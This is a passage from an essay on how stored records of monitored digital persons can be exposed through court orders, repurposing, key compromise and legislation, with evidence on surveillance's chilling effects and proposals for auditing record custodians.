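A record can also leave protected storage lawfully. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the logs as evidence.

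The order covered consumers and many business customers, almost none of whom had any connection to the lawsuit. That autumn the judge ended OpenAI's duty to save new conversations, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

Customers with a zero-retention agreement were exempt. Axoflow concludes that the only reliable way to keep data out of such an order is not to store it, but a long-memory monitor has to store data. Leaving the records with customers might help, because a court would then have to send orders to many custodians instead of a single order to one company that holds everything.

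Officials also find new uses for records they collected for another purpose. In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from TraceTogether, its Covid app, only to trace infections. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could obtain the data under an existing law and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then restricted police access to seven categories of serious crime, which still allowed more than the government had originally promised.

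A German case is more worrying for supporters of split keys, because both keyholders cooperated when they were supposed to refuse, and nobody had to break any encryption. The Luca app recorded who had visited restaurants and bars, and encrypted the lists so that a health office and the venue both had to release them. In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz, and the police wanted witnesses. According to the app's operator, the health office simulated a Covid case and the restaurant then agreed to release its data. The police contacted 21 guests. Prosecutors later admitted that they had lacked a legal basis.

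Legislatures can remove the restriction altogether. American law required census answers to be kept confidential, but Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War, after people had already answered. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found in 2007 that the Census Bureau had used the suspension in 1943 to give the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

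### Fifty years of small risks

A low risk each year becomes a high one if the record lasts long enough. Suppose that each keyholder has a 1% chance per year of losing its key through theft, a court order or betrayal. If one keyholder guards a record for 50 years, the chance that someone else gets the key is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

Splitting the key between three keyholders, any two of whom can open the record, helps much less than one might expect:

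| Arrangement | Chance of exposure within 50 years |
|---|---|
| One keyholder | About 39% |
| Any two of three, with the same pieces throughout | About 34% |
| Any two of three, with new pieces every year | About 1.5% |

If the pieces of the key never change, a thief can steal one in year 5 and another in year 40, then combine them. The keyholders can prevent this by dividing the same key again every year, using new random numbers, and destroying the old pieces. A piece from year 5 can't be combined with one from year 40, so the thief has to steal two within the same year.

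The last figure is correct only if the three risks are independent, and the Mainz case shows they may not be. A single law could also compel all three keyholders. Choosing keyholders in different countries would reduce this danger, though a digital person's own government might refuse to accept foreign keyholders.

New pieces don't help if someone has already copied the encrypted record and later finds a way to break the cipher. The custodian can re-encrypt its own copy with a better method, but the thief's copy still has the old protection. If a record would still be dangerous to reveal in fifty years, this is a strong reason to delete it once it stops being useful, however good the encryption seems today.

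### What people stop doing

A record that nobody opens can still change people's behaviour if they expect someone to open it. The fear that may have reduced fraud in Maennig and Wilhelm's study might also deter lawful conduct.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) is the best-known attempt to measure this. Penney studied 48 Wikipedia articles, all legal to read, on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. He chose them using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had used to monitor social media. Monthly views had been rising, but after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, they fell by 20 to 30%, depending on the measure, and then continued to decline.

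A single before-and-after comparison leaves room for other explanations. The Boston Marathon bombing took place two months before the leaks, so some of the fall could be fading interest in terrorism. Views of the article on Hamas spiked during fighting in Gaza in late 2012, which also affected the trend before the leaks, but Penney still found a drop after removing that article. The view counts left out Wikipedia's mobile site, which more people were starting to use. That shift might explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one, and Penney didn't find the same drop in comparison articles on other subjects.

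Other studies give mixed support. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries, and raters scored each term for how much trouble searching for it might cause. After June 2013, people searched less for terms they thought could get them into trouble with the US government. However, Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found that public interest in privacy rose only briefly after the leaks. People may avoid a few sensitive topics without taking lasting steps to protect themselves.

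Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) ran an experiment with 255 people, reminding some of them about government surveillance before asking whether they would comment online about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to express an opinion they believed most others rejected, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, but random assignment makes it easier to tell whether the reminder caused the difference.

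The evidence on stored records in particular is weaker. In a 2008 poll of about 1,000 Germans, roughly half said that the new data retention law would put them off contacting a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor by phone or email. Only 11% said they had already avoided using the phone or email because of the law. Opponents of the law commissioned the poll, and people often overestimate how much they will change their habits.

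Surveillance probably deters some lawful conduct, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The effect on a digital person could be larger, because a German worried about surveillance could visit a counsellor in person, while a digital person's only unmonitored option is to stay silent. Encryption and secure hardware would reduce this harm only if the person trusted them, and a person whose host can fake every certificate has good reason not to.

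### Audits from the other side

Dragos's method needed no permission from the companies it tested. OpenRouter is now adapting it for continuous use, and a digital person could do something similar with their own action history:

1. They open an empty account with an outside service and send themselves its password through the gateway. The monitor records the message, but no friend or shop ever sees it.
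2. They use each password only once, and send different ones on different days and through different routes.
3. If anyone tries to log in, the service alerts a representative who doesn't depend on the host.
4. The representative uses the password to work out which part of the record has leaked, and roughly when.

If a thief who reads the record has a 1% chance of trying any particular password, the chance of trying at least one of 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A custodian who read the record out of curiosity, or a government that used it only to build profiles, would probably never try any. The monitor might also mistake the passwords for signs of fraud, so the person should register sealed copies with an auditor beforehand.

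Custodians could detect less conspicuous readers by entering every use of a key in a public log that nobody can alter. Each person could then see how often someone had opened their record. Because immediate entries might warn real plotters, custodians could delay each entry until the investigation had ended, with an independent limit on the delay. Secret court orders would need the same limit, or the log would omit some of the readers people most need to know about.

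With enough audits, auditors could estimate how often custodians fail. To be 95% confident that fewer than one custodian in a thousand fails each year, they would need about 3,000 custodian-years without a detected failure, such as 300 custodians tested for ten years. At a rate of one in a thousand, a single custodian would still have about a 5% chance of losing its key within 50 years.

Researchers could study deterrence by randomly assigning volunteers to monitors that keep records for 30 days or two years. They could compare how often each group contacted lawyers, doctors or unpopular political groups, using totals with random noise added so that the study didn't expose anyone. Some volunteers should also be able to run the audits, so that researchers can learn whether checking the protection themselves makes people less cautious.

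None of this can show whether the record would stay protected under a law passed by a future government. We could learn a lot from ten years of clean audits about how well the record is protected from thieves and careless staff, but very little about whether the keyholders would refuse an order in year 40.
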